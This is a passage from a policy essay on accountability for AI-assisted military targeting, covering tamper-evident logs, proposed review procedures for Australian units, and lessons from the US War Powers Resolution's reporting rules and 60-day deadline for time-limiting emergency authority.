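One format in that survey makes tampering easier to detect. Each entry contains a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the previous entry. If someone changes the handover time from 08:46 to 08:36, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so division should hold a recent copy. Even with that copy, the method can't detect an entry that was false when written.

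The Cove's article proposes five procedures for Australian units that use AI to help choose targets:

- The operator says the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data aloud, and the commander acknowledges each one.
- Staff flag a recommendation if its data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if the model has changed recently.
- A second officer must agree to strikes above a set level of risk.
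- A legal officer asks five questions, including whether the target would be lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
- Afterwards, the unit reviews the strike and passes what it learns up to the formation.

These are suggestions for units to try, and the article offers no test results. In its example, a commander has 90 seconds to decide and a lawyer has 30 seconds to advise. That leaves six seconds for each of the five questions, so some answers would have to be ready in advance. The spoken check takes much less work, because a recorder can capture it without anyone filling in a form. In an emergency, the approving officer should also say where his authority comes from and when it ends.

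Under U.S. Navy regulations, nobody should impose a reporting requirement unless the information is expected to be worth significantly more than the total burden, and officials must periodically look for reports to combine or abolish. This is a sensible test for records of how emergency authority was used. Full records are easily justified for a fires officer who can use only four munitions. At 1,000 targets a day, a force would have to rely on automatic recording and review a sample, along with every strike that may have harmed civilians.

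### The War Powers Resolution

The United States has tried to put a clock on its president's use of force. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over President Richard Nixon's veto, after a bombing campaign in Cambodia that the government had hidden from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) sets out the main rules for a president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war:

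- He must report to Congress within 48 hours, giving the circumstances, his legal authority and the expected scope and duration.
- He must stop within 60 days unless Congress authorises the action, extends the deadline or cannot physically meet because of an armed attack on the country.
- He may take another 30 days if he certifies that the safety of the troops requires it while he withdraws them.
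- He must report at least every six months on deployments that continue.

Presidents have mostly obeyed the War Powers Resolution's reporting rule and avoided its 60-day deadline. In *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, Bridgeman (2020) analysed all 105 unclassified 48-hour reports filed up to the end of 2019. She and her colleagues judged that 38 of them involved actual or imminent hostilities, which start the 60-day clock, but only one cited the provision that starts it. In 17 of the 38, the action lasted no more than a day or two. Of the other 21 reports, 19 gave no end date beyond the completion of the mission, and one gave no estimate. The president's next report to Congress was then not due until four months after the deadline.

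Several administrations have also argued that a pause in the fighting stops the 60-day clock. The Reagan administration reported six clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents. On 1 May 2026, the deadline for that year's war with Iran, Donald Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since 7 April. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, finds this hard to accept because the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and had fired on an Iranian ship on 19 April.

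The same argument could extend the brigade's delegation. If the captain's link failed again at 09:10, the fires officer might call it a new emergency and claim another 90 minutes. The draft should allow one period per mission and require someone else to approve a second period.

An exception suspends the president's deadline if an attack leaves Congress unable to meet and review the president's actions. The draft has no such exception, so the fires officer's authority ends even if nobody is left to renew it. The exception for Congress is defensible because a country under attack on that scale can't simply stop fighting, whereas a brigade can usually do without a few more strikes on ships.

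Congress has struggled to enforce the law. According to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, both chambers adopted a resolution in June directing Trump to withdraw from hostilities, but the White House disputed its validity, and the Senate rejected another resolution 48 to 51 on 19 November. Congress can instead pass a measure that requires the president's signature, but Just Security notes that Congress would then need a supermajority to override his veto.

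Anderson still thinks the law has some force. Trump claimed to be complying with it, and presidents depend more on Congress as a war goes on. Bridgeman notes that Congress authorised the major wars since Vietnam in her data, but cautions that the data can't show the law was the reason.

### When one side holds the information

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit is weak partly because the president supplies most of the facts that determine whether it applies. Congress has to argue with him about when hostilities began and whether they have stopped. Software can end a munition's permission to attack at a set time without anyone having to settle such questions. Time limits in software therefore work better than reporting duties when the person using force controls the information.

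Software can't judge whether an attack was justified, and the fires officer holds most of the evidence. His console should automatically send pictures and decisions to division before he knows whether the attack went well. If these records are missing, investigators should first check whether other records from the same place survived, since units under bombardment can lose data, and then ask him to explain.

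An enemy could exploit published details of a delegation, as Feaver and Geers warned about nuclear delegations. That risk doesn't justify withholding the details from investigators with security clearance, or the basic findings from everyone else. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab. In July, Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. By late September the Pentagon had not published its report, which officials said had been nearly complete for several months.

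The Pentagon could publish a short finding by a fixed date, covering who died, whether anyone broke the rules and what has changed, without revealing how its software works. Congress would still need a penalty it was willing to use if the Pentagon missed the date. Democrats are also considering using the government funding bill to try to block the war in Iran, according to Murray in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*.
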